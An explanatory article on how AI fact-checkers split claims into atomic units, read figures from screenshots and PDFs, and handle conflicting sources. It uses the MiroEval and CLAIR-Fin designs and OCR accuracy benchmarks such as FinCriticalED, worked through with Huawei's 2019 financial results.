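# Checking claims against images, documents and the web: how AI systems extract figures, compare them with primary sources and handle conflicts

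## What is being checked, and against what?

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether evidence supports a written statement. For most of the field's history, that evidence was text. Newer systems, built on large language models, also take in images and uploaded files and search the web for more evidence. Numerical claims are a good test of these systems because a person can usually trace a number to an organisation's published document and check whether they match.

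A case from *MiroEval* (2026) illustrates the whole task. *MiroEval* is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method) that the company MiroMind built to grade deep research systems, which are AI agents that search in many steps and write long reports with sources. In this case, an AI-written report states that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics maker, had revenue of 858,833 million yuan in 2019, an operating profit of 77,835 million and an operating margin of 9.1%. The user had uploaded a screenshot of a table with five years of Huawei's results, and Huawei's 2019 annual report is on the web as a PDF. A second AI system checks the sentence. It finds the three figures in both the screenshot and the annual report, divides profit by revenue to get 9.07%, and judges the sentence correct.

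The screenshot is an attachment, meaning any file that the user supplies with the question, such as an image, a PDF, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The annual report is the primary source, the document in which the body responsible for a figure first published it. MiroEval describes the Huawei case as a three-layer cross-check using the screenshot, the annual report and arithmetic. But the screenshot shows the same table as the annual report, so the match between them establishes that the copy is faithful and that Huawei published these figures. A checker can't count the two as independent evidence of what Huawei earned.

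### Atomic claims

The Huawei sentence makes three assertions, and each could be false by itself. Checkers therefore try to break prose into atomic claims, each asserting one checkable thing. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for spotting unsupported statements in the output of language models, has the model keep dividing a statement until a document can confirm or deny each proposition and no proposition has smaller parts that are true or false on their own. One of its worked examples divides "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into five propositions, including that the motorcycle is blue and that it is parked. Another is "the doors are paint", which the original phrase does not assert.

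Other methods limit how far a claim can be split. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a study of hallucination in research agents, asks for claims that are indivisible, keep the original meaning, can be checked, and make sense without their context. Its instructions allow a split only between parallel facts. For figures, independence from context is probably the hardest of these requirements to meet. A checker can't verify "Revenue was 858,833 million" without the company, the year and the currency. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for decomposing claims, splitting a sentence about Albert Einstein leaves a second claim that begins with "He". A repair step has to restore the name before anyone can verify that claim alone.

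In practice, the splitting can be coarse. MiroEval describes its units as atomic claims, yet the three figures in the Huawei sentence received a single verdict. That is harmless when all three are right, but another MiroEval case shows the problem. A report stated that American shale oil and weak demand drove the oil price from about $110 a barrel to below $40 in the second half of 2014. The explanation is sound, but the end point is wrong, since Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $62 in December 2014. The checker marked the whole statement wrong. A human annotator had marked it right, and the final review sided with the checker. If the statement had been split first, most of it would have passed and one figure would have failed, which is more informative than either verdict.

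### Four verdicts

The checker is the system that gathers evidence on a claim and gives the claim a label, called the verdict. Two labels, supported and refuted, are enough if the checker is given a single piece of evidence that is sure to settle the matter. A checker that has to find its own evidence may find nothing useful. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three labels: Right when the evidence supports the statement, Wrong when it contradicts it, and Unknown when there is too little to tell. Without Unknown, a true but obscure claim would have to be marked as an error.

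With several sources there is a further difficulty, which is that they may disagree. The LiuGong 856HE is an electric wheel loader. A technical review that a user attached gives its battery capacity as 350 kWh; the manufacturer's product page gives 432 kWh. Both sources are credible, and different versions of the machine may explain the gap. A checker that has only two labels must pick one source without telling anyone that it did so. MiroEval adds a fourth verdict for this situation, which gives the following set:

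- RIGHT: the evidence supports the claim.
- WRONG: the evidence contradicts it.
- CONFLICT: different sources lead to inconsistent conclusions.
- UNKNOWN: the evidence does not settle the claim.

UNKNOWN is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a verdict or a value. A modality conflict occurs when an image and a text support different answers to the same question. For example, there would have been a modality conflict if the Huawei screenshot had shown one revenue and the text of a web page another.

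MiroEval publishes counts for ten systems on the 30 tasks with attachments, about 14,100 statements in all. Of these, roughly 74% were RIGHT, 8% WRONG, 14% UNKNOWN and 3% CONFLICT. The two extra labels, UNKNOWN and CONFLICT, together covered more than twice as many statements as WRONG. The CONFLICT figure may understate how often sources disagree, because the benchmark reports that label only for tasks with attachments. Disputes between web pages on text-only tasks do not appear in the counts.

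Four-way labelling is older than these systems. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims with evidence from the web, added a "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" class because sources can legitimately disagree. *AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a later dataset with the same labels, defines this class to also include claims that are true but misleading. The class is therefore broader than CONFLICT, and shares of "conflicting" claims from the two traditions are not comparable.

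### How a model takes in an image

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it handles as lists of numbers. A multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, needs the image in a similar form. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to such models, describes the usual method. The software cuts the image into a grid of square patches, flattens the pixel values of each patch into one long list, and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector. It adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. An encoder network then relates the patches to one another. According to *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a learned connecting layer then converts the results into the language model's number format, and the language model writes its answer with the patches as part of its input.

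No step in this chain has to produce a list of characters. The model writes "858,833" because that string is a likely continuation given the image patches and the question.

Anthropic's *Vision* guide for its Claude models gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels, so a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels becomes 69 × 39 = 2,691 patches. The newer Claude models shrink a screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449 before reading it, and the older ones shrink it to 1456 by 819. A digit that was 20 pixels tall ends up about 13 pixels tall on the newer models and under 8 on the older ones. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible and suggests cropping. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and its GPT-6 Astra model keeps all but very large images at full size by default. OpenAI's documentation still lists small text as a weakness, along with rotated text and graphs that use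 colour or line style to convey meaning.

When given a PDF, Anthropic's system converts each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and supplies both to the model. If the extracted text is accurate, the model can read the digits as characters instead of relying on the image, which is all it has with a screenshot.

Optical character recognition (OCR) is the older way to get text out of an image, and it has a narrower job. Li and colleagues define it as faithful transcription. The output should contain everything legible in the chosen part of the image, and nothing that a reader could not confirm from the image. Document parsing recovers the tables, layout and reading order along with the text. Li and colleagues count parsing as part of OCR, and some benchmarks also use the term for answering questions about a document. Calculating a margin from two cells of a table is neither transcription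 nor parsing, because the result does not appear on the page.

A classical OCR program returns every piece of text with its coordinates, so a checker can go back to the spot and look. A multimodal model that answers a question about a table may leave no such record. Many recent OCR systems, however, are themselves multimodal models, and they share a fault. When the image is too coarse or the layout unfamiliar, the model can fall back on what usually comes next. Li and colleagues report fabricated text, phantom table rows and omissions. They also describe a test of one small document parser on scrambled text, where the surrounding words give no help. The parser recognised 55.4% correctly, and 72.1% after its developers added pixel reconstruction to its training. Both results are for images shrunk to 448 pixels on the long side, so they exaggerate the problem for a good scan. Still, revenue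 figures present a similar difficulty, because nothing around "858,8" predicts the next digit.

Benchmarks do not always reveal such faults. Another parser, olmOCR 2, invented text when given a blank page, and its developers found that a bug had kept blank pages out of its training data. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its benchmark scores stayed the same.

### Five operations and their errors

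Any checker has to split the text into claims, extract figures from the evidence it already has, retrieve more evidence, compare the figures, and judge each claim.

Splitting can lose a claim, which then never gets a verdict. *SciLens* (2026), a system that verifies scientific claims against tables and other evidence, also sorts claims into central ones, which the table must prove, and background ones, which pass unless the table contradicts them. Sorting saves effort, but a central claim mislabeled as background can pass without proof.

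Extraction means recovering a figure along with the information needed to interpret it. The instructions in SciLens call for the row name, column name, cell value and unit, plus a written calculation wherever the claim involves an average, a ratio or a difference. A misread digit is the obvious error, but reading the wrong column is harder to notice, because in a five-year table it gives a real Huawei revenue figure for the wrong year. Dropping the unit turns 858,833 million yuan into 858,833.

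A checker that fails to retrieve the annual report may return UNKNOWN for a true claim. If it instead retrieves a news article with the same mistake as the claim, it may return RIGHT for a false one. The second failure is worse because it looks like confirmation.

Comparison is easy when figures clearly match or clearly differ. The calculated 9.07% and the stated 9.1% agree after rounding, while 350 kWh and 432 kWh are too far apart for rounding to explain. Restated accounts, different reporting periods and vague wording make comparison harder. SciLens checks exact numbers strictly and marks approximate language separately, so that a later stage can decide whether the stated size is reasonable.

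Judging combines the separate findings into one label. CLATTER counts a claim as supported only if the document supports every component, so a component that the document never mentions makes the claim unsupported, just as a contradiction does. This rule suits a test of whether a summary stays within its source. In open research, it would treat missing evidence as an error, which is the confusion UNKNOWN is meant to prevent.

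### From single texts to whole reports

Early datasets checked claims against text. One was FEVER (2018), which Cao and colleagues list with 185,445 claims. *Reading and Reasoning over Chart Images for Evidence-based Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Cocarascu and Simperl, 2023) introduced ChartFC, which has 15,886 claims, each paired with a bar chart that software drew from a Wikipedia table. The researchers labelled claims "supports" or "refutes" rather than "true" or "false" because they judged each claim only against its chart. Their model, ChartBERT, used OCR to read the text in the chart, passed the words and their positions to a language model, and reached 63.8% accuracy.

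That was a weak result, since answering "supports" every time would have scored 55.6% on the test set. A model given the underlying table instead of the chart scored only 69.3%, so a good deal of the difficulty lay in reasoning about the numbers as well as in reading the charts.

*ChartCheck* (Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) used about 1,700 real charts from Wikimedia Commons and about 10,500 claims written by people. Humans scored 95.7%. The best system, which converted each chart into a table for a text model to read, scored 73.8%. The conversion discarded colour, so the system could not check claims that identified a line or bar by its colour, and mistakes at one stage carried over into the next. The model scores date from 2023 and are no guide to how a model of late 2026 reads a chart.

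In these two datasets, someone else had already chosen the evidence. AVerImaTeC, by Cao and colleagues, instead contains 1,297 real claims that pair a text with an image and need evidence from the open web. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced a checker for whole research reports. It splits a report into parts, extracts the statements that contain numbers, dates, names or events, and searches the web for evidence on each. It does so whether or not the report gives a citation, because a citation check establishes only that the cited page supports the sentence, and the page may be wrong. They ran it on 900 reports from nine commercial deep research systems. MiroEval, from March 2026, built on that design but required the checker to consult the user's attachments as well as the web.

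## How does a system get from a screenshot to a verdict?

The factuality checker in *MiroEval* takes a user's question, the files attached to it, and a finished report. A model splits the report into statements. For each statement, an agent (a language model that can call tools and choose each step based on earlier results) gathers evidence from the web and the attached files, then gives one of the four verdicts. The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

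This checker builds on one by Wang and colleagues, in which the agent has access to the surrounding part of the report and the original research task while it verifies a statement. The agent can therefore recover context missing from a sentence like "Revenue was 858,833 million", but it could still miss a year that appears only in an earlier part of the report.

*MiroEval* writes the evidence for a statement s as

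E(s) = E_search(s) ∪ E_attach(s)

where E_search(s) is what the agent found on the web and E_attach(s) is what it found in the user's files. The union sign means that everything goes into one pool. The formula gives no item more weight than another, and it has no way to mark two items as copies of the same table. The agent has to notice such things itself when it chooses a label. Only RIGHT counts towards a report's score, so a true statement that the agent could not confirm costs the report as much as a false one.

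To check claims against the web, *MiroEval*'s code sends searches to Serper and fetches pages through Jina, both outside services. Fang and Mackenzie (2026) object to checkers that depend on commercial search, because an outside company controls the ranking and does not disclose how it works. If a claim gets a different verdict on a second run, it is hard to tell whether the model reasoned differently or the search returned different pages. *MiroEval* suggests this may have affected its own results, where one system's factuality score was 73.7, 70.0 and 72.7 in three runs.

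### Two routes into an attachment

To consult a file, the agent calls an attachment tool, which handles the file in one of two ways depending on its format.

Images, PDFs and plain-text files go straight to a multimodal model together with the agent's query. The model works from the page as laid out, so it can use the position of a number under its heading, and no conversion step can scramble the table first. But the model may misread a digit or read from the wrong column, and the agent can then receive the error in a fluent answer with no transcript to check it against.

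Asking the model again helps only partly. In *CLAIR-Fin*, a paper on a question-answering system for financial reports, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) found that a vision model can extract the same table differently on repeated calls, even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

The multimodal model cannot accept spreadsheets and slides directly, so the tool converts them to text, cuts the text into chunks, and retrieves the chunks that seem relevant to the query. This works for long files because the agent never has to load a whole workbook. But a chunk may contain a row of figures without the headings that explain them, and a chart on a slide may produce little or no text.

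Huawei's 2019 annual report shows how much layout matters. Its table of five-year highlights has a single 2019 heading over two columns, one in US dollars and one in yuan. The extracted text therefore has five years in the heading but six numbers in the revenue row. Pairing them from left to right assigns the 2019 dollar figure, 122,972, to 2019 and the 2019 yuan figure, 858,833, to 2018. In the text extracted from the revenue bar chart below the table, 858,833 is the third of five values, so matching by position would assign it to 2017.

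A PDF uploaded by the user would avoid this problem because it goes to the multimodal model, but one that the agent finds on the web comes through the page-reading service, probably as text, so it can have the same problem.

### The Huawei case in full

To check the statement about Huawei's 2019 results, the agent first sends the user's screenshot to the multimodal model, because it is an image. The evidence returned contains three rows, with 858,833 for revenue, 77,835 for operating profit and 9.1% for the margin. The agent then searches the web, finds the annual report, and takes the same three figures from the highlights table. The evidence from the report also includes the 2019 column label and the unit, millions of yuan. The evidence quoted from the screenshot has neither, so a person auditing the record could confirm the year and the currency only from the annual report.

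Finally, the checker divides profit by revenue. *MiroEval* gives the result as 9.07%, and its final review of the case repeats that number, but the correct quotient is 0.09063, or 9.06%. Both round to the stated 9.1%, so the verdict of RIGHT stands, and the human annotator agreed with it. If the report had stated the margin as 9.07%, though, the checker would probably have passed the wrong figure because of its own arithmetic error. The division also gives little protection against reading the wrong column, because profit over revenue is 9.06% in the dollar column too.

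The model appears to have written the quotient itself, and nothing in the published record suggests that it used a calculator. A few lines of ordinary code would have avoided the error.

### A design built for finance

CLAIR-Fin, published in August 2026, uses fixed rules for several of these steps. It answers questions about long financial reports instead of grading someone else's text. It doesn't search the web, so the primary source has to be in its collection from the start. Its first step is still similar to a checker's, in that a planning model turns the question into one to eight atomic claims. The model labels each claim as a specific number, a trend, a cause, or a ratio derived from two other figures. Separate agents then look for evidence in prose, tables and charts. All the agents run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, but they have different instructions.

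The search starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that software computes for each passage so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. Financial terms cause trouble here. Faria and colleagues noticed that "overall balance of payments" and "current account balance" could lie almost equally close to a query, although they are different quantities. They therefore fetch four times as many passages as they need and rank them by a mixed score:

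score = 0.65 × 1 / (1 + distance) + 0.35 × (terms shared with the claim ÷ terms in the claim)

Suppose the claim is about the overall balance of payments, which is three words without "of". The correct row contains all three, while a row labelled "current account balance" contains one. If both rows are at the same distance from the claim, word overlap adds 0.35 to the correct row's score and about 0.12 to the other's. The prose agent keeps the eight best passages, the table agent six and the chart agent five.

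The system stores every table both as a whole and row by row. It also has the vision model extract each table up to three times. Two extractions agree if they have the same shape and at least 80% of their cells match. If no two agree, the system keeps the first one for the record but never uses its cells as evidence. This is a sensible way to handle unstable readings, but the threshold is lenient. Huawei's highlights table has 66 numeric cells, and thirteen of them could differ between two extractions that still count as agreeing. Agreement also shows only that a reading is reproducible, not that it is correct, as Faria and colleagues point out, so a table can pass even if the model misreads a blurred digit the same way each time.

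When a row has two usable cells, ordinary code computes the change between them. Huawei's revenue rose from 721,202 million yuan in 2018 to 858,833 million in 2019, an increase of 19.1%. If the row already contains percentages, the change can be expressed in two ways. Huawei's operating margin fell from 10.2% to 9.1%, which is a drop of 1.1 percentage points, or 10.8% in relative terms. The code supplies both figures, and the drafting model is told not to swap them. The paper's two formulas cover only changes along a row. They don't cover dividing Huawei's profit by its revenue, which combines two rows and is the calculation that went wrong in *MiroEval*.

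The system keeps chart readings in hedged prose, such as "about 4.5%", so that an estimate isn't mistaken for an exact value. In one of the paper's examples, a chart reading of 4.5% conflicts with a table cell of 4.22%, and the system bases its answer on the table.

### Weights, debate and audit

Faria and colleagues use a table of fixed weights, set by hand, to determine how much each kind of evidence counts for each type of claim.

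| Type of claim | Table | Calculated | Prose | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific number | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Trend | 0.45 | – | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Cause | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Ratio | 0.40 | 0.60 | – | – |

The system first adds up the weights of the kinds of evidence it has found for a claim, and sends the claim to debate if the total is below 0.75. For Huawei's 2019 revenue, a table cell alone gives 0.55, so the claim would be debated. If the report's prose also states the full figure, the total rises to 0.95, because the system counts the passage as prose and also files any complete figure taken from prose under "calculated".

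The total depends only on which kinds of evidence were found, so a table and a paragraph that give different revenues add as much as a pair that agree. The paper describes this step as sending weak or conflicting evidence to debate, but the formula has no term for conflict. Causal claims also pass easily, because one prose passage is worth exactly 0.75, which is enough to skip the debate. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that overstated causes are therefore the errors least likely to be challenged.

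In a debate, one agent drafts an answer from the evidence. A separate model call then checks whether the evidence supports the draft, and if it doesn't, the agent can revise it once. Next, an opposing agent looks for six kinds of fault, including a wrong fiscal year, a cause inferred from correlation alone, and a chart value stated too precisely. If it finds a serious fault, the draft goes back for revision, at most twice.

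The system audits every claim at the end, whether or not it was debated. It multiplies each kind of evidence's weight by the confidence of its best item, and the kind with the highest product leads. A model receives the evidence in order of authority and writes one sentence. A second model call checks that sentence against the evidence, and if the sentence fails, the system reports insufficient evidence for the claim. If no claim passes, the system abstains from the whole question. Claims that pass are labeled "strongly supported" if the highest product is at least 0.5, and "supported" otherwise. Trend claims can't be labeled "strongly supported" because no kind of evidence has a weight above 0.45 for them.

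### What each part contributed

Faria and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions about one document, the annual report of Bangladesh's central bank. It answered 59.2% fully correctly, 23.6% partly correctly and 11.8% incorrectly, and abstained on 5.4%. They then ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see what it contributed.

| Version | Faithfulness | Fully correct | Answered |
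|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.889 | 59.2% | 94.6% |
| Without source weights | 0.883 | 58.5% | 94.0% |
| Without the check before criticism | 0.857 | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Without the final audit's check | 0.845 | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| Without debate | 0.770 | 52.4% | 89.6% |
| Single-pass retrieval | 0.780 | – | – |
| HyDE retrieval | 0.874 | – | – |

Faithfulness is a score from another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer. An answer can get a perfect score and still be wrong if the evidence comes from the wrong row. The last two rows show simpler systems. Single-pass retrieval fetches passages once and answers from them. HyDE first has a model write a hypothetical answer, then searches for passages that resemble it. The full system clearly beats single-pass retrieval, but its lead over HyDE is only 0.015. The paper reports no correctness figures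 for either simpler system, so we can't tell whether nine agents get more questions right than one well-built search.

The source weights changed which kind of evidence ranked highest in 51.5% of decisions, yet removing them lowered the share of fully correct answers by only 0.7 percentage points, or three or four questions in 500. Either the competing sources usually gave the same figure, or the drafting model, which receives all the evidence anyway, usually picked the right figure without the weights.

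Debate made the largest difference. Without it, the system scored slightly below single-pass retrieval. Faria and colleagues say debate rescues claims that would otherwise fail the audit after one weak draft. That is hard to reconcile with their instructions for the auditing model, which does not see either side's arguments and writes a new draft from the evidence. Debate does influence the verdict through the critic's findings and its recommendation on abstaining, but a better-worded draft should not carry over into the published answer. Faria and colleagues also did not test a fixed number of rounds for every disputed claim, so the gain is evidence for having a debate but not for adjusting its length to the claim.

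Without the audit's check, the share of questions answered fell from 94.6% to 93.5%. This looks odd because the check is meant to withhold unsupported claims, so removing it should let more answers through.

CLAIR-Fin also gives each surviving claim a risk score, based on the confidence of the support check, the weight of the winning evidence, any repairs and any serious faults that the critic found. The score's correlation with correctness was −0.072. A negative correlation is expected, since riskier claims should be wrong more often, but with 500 questions chance would produce one at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in nine. The score is therefore not a reliable way to decide which answers to recheck.

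Two banking professionals, who did not see the system's confidence scores, also rated the correctness of the answers, at 4.18 and 4.05 out of 5. Faithfulness was highest for questions that drew on both text and a table (0.915) and lowest for questions that depended on a chart alone (0.850). These results come from one English-language report and one model family, and the model was already two years old when the paper appeared.

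### Where the model decides and where rules do

Both designs leave the reading of images to a language model. They differ in what happens around that reading.

| Step | *MiroEval* | CLAIR-Fin |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | Model | Model, with a limit of eight and four fixed types |
| Reading a table image | Model | Model, up to three times; a rule discards unstable tables |
| Finding passages | Model writes the searches; outside services rank web pages | Fixed score and fixed number of passages |
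| Arithmetic | Apparently the model | Code, for changes along a row |
| Choosing between sources | Model | Fixed weights order the evidence; a model drafts from it |
| Deciding to look harder | Model | Fixed threshold of 0.75 |
| Final verdict | Model picks one of four labels | Model judges support; fixed cut-offs set the label |

Rules are easiest to justify for arithmetic. Code that divides 77,835 by 858,833 gives the same correct answer every time, so nobody has to trust a model's working. Rules for choosing sources are harder to justify, though they are easy to inspect. CLAIR-Fin logs every decision beside the one that equal weights would have produced, so a reviewer can see where the weights mattered. But Faria and colleagues never tested the weights against human judgements of which source was right. A preference for tables over prose would also give the wrong answer whenever the table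 had a misprint that the text corrected. The agent in *MiroEval* isn't bound by such a rule, so it could notice the misprint, but it could also miss it.

Rules also depend on knowing the material in advance. CLAIR-Fin can extract a table three times and store its rows separately because it processes its documents before anyone asks a question, and because a central bank's report contains many tables with labelled rows. *MiroEval* has to handle whatever a user uploads, from a photographed label on a can of cat food to a set of medical records, as well as web pages it has not processed before. It would be difficult to write a fixed table of weights that covers all of these.

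Even with these rules, the model still takes part in the final judgement. In CLAIR-Fin, the same model with the same instructions checks whether the evidence supports a sentence, first before the criticism and again at the audit. It must treat any number that does not match exactly as unsupported, and the sentence fails by default if the call breaks off. But a model that tends to accept figures from the wrong fiscal year can do so at both checks, and Faria and colleagues concede that having two checkpoints would not catch such a bias.

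## How accurately do models read figures printed in screenshots and PDFs?

Both systems described above depend on a model reading figures correctly off a page. Even if every digit is right, the fact is wrong if the model misreads the unit or the period. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) represents a financial fact as a record with seven parts: the entity, the attribute (revenue, for example), the value, the unit, the period, the polarity (profit or loss, debit or credit) and the place on the page where the fact appears.

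### What has to survive besides the digits

Accountants often print a negative amount in parentheses, so a model that copies "(1,200)" as "1,200" turns a loss into a gain. A lost decimal point changes an interest rate of 11.00% into 1100%. A heading such as "in millions" applies to every figure beneath it but may appear only once on the page. The row label gives the quantity, the column heading usually gives the year, and the page header or title often gives the company's name.

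Cropping is risky because much of the information needed to interpret a figure is some distance from it. For example, a user might crop a screenshot of Huawei's five-year table to the revenue row to make the digits easier to read. The row has six numbers, starting with 122,972, 858,833 and 721,202. Without the headings, nothing shows that the first is in dollars and the other two are in yuan, that the first two are both for 2019, or that all of them are in millions. A model could reasonably conclude that revenue rose sevenfold in a year. A crop that follows Anthropic's advice on small text therefore has to keep the headings.

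*Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) measured the distance between figures and the headings that give their units in the 780-page finance accounts of the Indian state of Gujarat. Some amounts are in lakh (100,000 rupees) and others in crore (10 million rupees), so confusing the two changes a figure by a factor of 100. The heading is a median of 13 lines above the figure, and at most 143. A crop that starts 12 lines above a figure would therefore miss the unit at least half the time.

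Tamang and colleagues studied text that software cuts into chunks, but cropping an image removes the same lines that give a figure's unit and year. When they cut the accounts into chunks of 800 characters, 67.4% of the chunks with figures had no unit and 73.8% had no financial year. At 2,000 characters per chunk, copying the nearest headings into each chunk cut the share without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%. But 28.9% of chunks still had no year, because the document gives the year once for a table that runs over many pages. A screenshot of a whole page from the middle of such a table would also lack the year.

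### FinCriticalED

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *FINCRITICALED*, tested how much of this information survives when software transcribes a financial page. Their benchmark has 859 pages, most of them from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Four annotators with backgrounds in finance, accounting and computing marked 9,481 facts, about 11 per page:

- 3,142 reporting entities, such as company names
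- 2,930 numbers
- 1,384 financial concepts, such as "net income"
- 1,144 dates and periods
- 881 monetary units, which include currency symbols and scale words like "thousands"

At least two annotators independently labelled a fifth of the pages and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Each of 13 systems received an image of a page and had to write out the whole page in HTML, the markup language of web pages, so that tables kept their rows and columns. GPT-4o then looked for each marked fact in the output. Differently written versions of the same figure can count as equal, but signs, decimals and scale have to be intact. The score is

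fact accuracy = facts reproduced correctly ÷ all marked facts

The results ranged from 65.68% for Gemma 3n E4B, a small Google model, to 97.23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the table, all values are percentages, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with a correct transcription.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Numbers | Dates | Monetary units | Entities | Concepts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
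| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.84 | 98.59 | 97.99 | 97.06 | 94.02 | 98.94 | 97.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.00 | 97.77 | 97.99 | 97.65 | 94.26 | 98.48 | 96.92 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.10 | 93.24 | 98.53 | 88.89 | 97.84 | 100.00 | 96.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.68 | 98.47 | 96.99 | 97.65 | 93.18 | 99.24 | 96.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.81 | 97.24 | 97.82 | 97.65 | 94.18 | 98.94 | 96.74 |
| MinerU2.5 | 95.71 | 98.76 | 96.48 | 54.05 | 91.09 | 96.44 | 94.64 |
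| DeepSeek-OCR | 94.73 | 93.47 | 91.96 | 83.53 | 92.27 | 94.36 | 92.67 |
| PP-OCRv5 | 97.54 | 95.70 | 90.29 | 90.00 | 86.62 | 93.75 | 91.91 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.12 | 87.72 | 87.99 | 86.14 | 91.22 | 94.40 | 89.70 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 92.90 | 82.63 | 91.90 | 82.83 | 88.69 | 86.51 | 86.19 |
| GPT-5 | 91.81 | 66.83 | 94.48 | 92.35 | 89.19 | 91.77 | 81.65 |
| GPT-4o | 90.40 | 59.56 | 84.59 | 81.92 | 81.78 | 70.84 | 71.68 |
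| Gemma 3n E4B | 83.49 | 52.65 | 77.06 | 64.71 | 74.65 | 72.86 | 65.68 |

Word overlap is a poor guide to factual accuracy. MinerU2.5, a specialised document parser, scored 95.71% on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, and read numbers better than any other system tested, but it got only 54.05% of monetary units right. The average page has one marked monetary unit, so losing it barely changes the ROUGE-1 score, though it can change what every figure on the page means. ROUGE-1 can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.12 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick on ROUGE-1 but 7.22 points lower on facts.

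In He et al.'s table, numbers are the weakest category for the four systems with the lowest overall scores, monetary units for another four, and reporting entities for the remaining five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. This only partly supports the paper's conclusion that numbers and monetary units are consistently the most fragile kinds of fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.59% of numbers right but only 94.02% of entities, perhaps because names are long and the scoring requires the full string. A strong model may therefore be more likely to attach a correct figure to a garbled name than to get the figure wrong.

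GPT-4o and GPT-5 also did badly on numbers because they left out 31.35% and 24.0% of them, respectively, often because the HTML broke off partway through the page. Raising the output limit did not fix this. He and colleagues suggest that the models may be cautious about long financial pages. A checker can detect a page that stops halfway more easily than a wrong digit.

### What the score leaves out

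The published scores may be slightly too high. The formula above counts a missing fact as an error, but the instructions that He and colleagues gave GPT-4o divide by the number of facts it found in some recognisable form, so missing facts drop out of the calculation. Their worked example fits the instructions better than the formula. It gives a page with 23 facts a score of 90.0%, which is impossible with a denominator of 23 but would result from 18 correct out of 20 found. MinerU2.5's results also fit the instructions better. Weighting each category by its number of facts gives an average of 91.5%, well below the reported 94.64%.

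However, He and colleagues partly blame missing output for the low scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which makes sense only if omissions lowered those scores. If the published scores do exclude omissions, counting them would lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 97.23% to about 95.5% and GPT-5's from 81.65% to about 71%.

GPT-4o also had instructions to accept an exact match even if the surrounding text was different, so a figure copied correctly into the wrong column could pass. Expert reviewers found one such error, in which a Llama model moved an entry in a share-ownership form from the ownership-type column into the next one. The score is therefore closer to the proportion of facts whose text was copied correctly than to the proportion that a checker could safely use.

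The pages are fairly easy to read. None are blurred or compressed, because He and colleagues rendered them from web filings at 300 dots per inch. Three quarters are legal documents such as credit agreements, and only 44 are formal financial statements.

### From facts to pages

A checker that relies on a page usually needs several facts from it. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads each fact correctly with probability 0.9723 and the errors are independent, the chance that all 11 facts on an average page are right is

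0.9723^11 ≈ 0.73

so about 27% of pages would contain at least one error. At 95.5% per fact it would be 39%. If only the numbers matter, of which there are 3.4 per page, the share falls to about 5%.

He and colleagues also had financial experts review 306 transcribed pages, roughly 50 from each of six systems, not including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table below compares the share of pages where the experts found an error in a critical fact with the share expected if each page had 11 facts and errors occurred independently.

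| System | Fact accuracy | Pages with an error if errors were independent | Pages with an error, by expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.92% | 29% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 92.67% | 57% | 17.6% |
| MinerU2.5 | 94.64% | 45% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.68% | 97% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 | 81.65% | 89% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 65.68% | 99% | 74.5% |

The observed share is lower for every system. The most likely explanation is that errors cluster, so a few difficult pages account for many of them. For instance, if a model stops halfway down a page, it loses every fact below that point. Pages that mix tables with running text were the hardest, and Gemma 3n E4B made a critical error on every such page in the sample. The number of facts per page also varies, which lowers the expected share somewhat even without clustering. The comparison is rough because the reviewed pages are a small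 separate sample, with a margin of error of 10 to 14 percentage points.

If errors cluster for Claude Sonnet 4.6 too, its actual share of pages with errors is probably well below 27%. But clustering makes it less useful to check one figure against another from the same page, since reading from the wrong column can make both wrong.

### Compressed screenshots, photographs and faulty PDFs

Users often upload images that are much worse than a clean rendering. PureDocBench, a benchmark introduced in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), measures how much this matters. Its developers generated 1,475 pages, among them invoices, medical records and contracts, and made three versions of each:

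- Clean: a sharp rendering of the page.
- Digital: the same page with simulated damage, such as photocopying, compression or uneven lighting.
- Real: a phone photograph of a printout, a photocopy or a screen, or a screenshot that has been through social-media compression.

The content is identical in all three, so any difference in a model's score comes from the image. The score runs from 0 to 100 and averages how closely the text, formulas and tables match the original.

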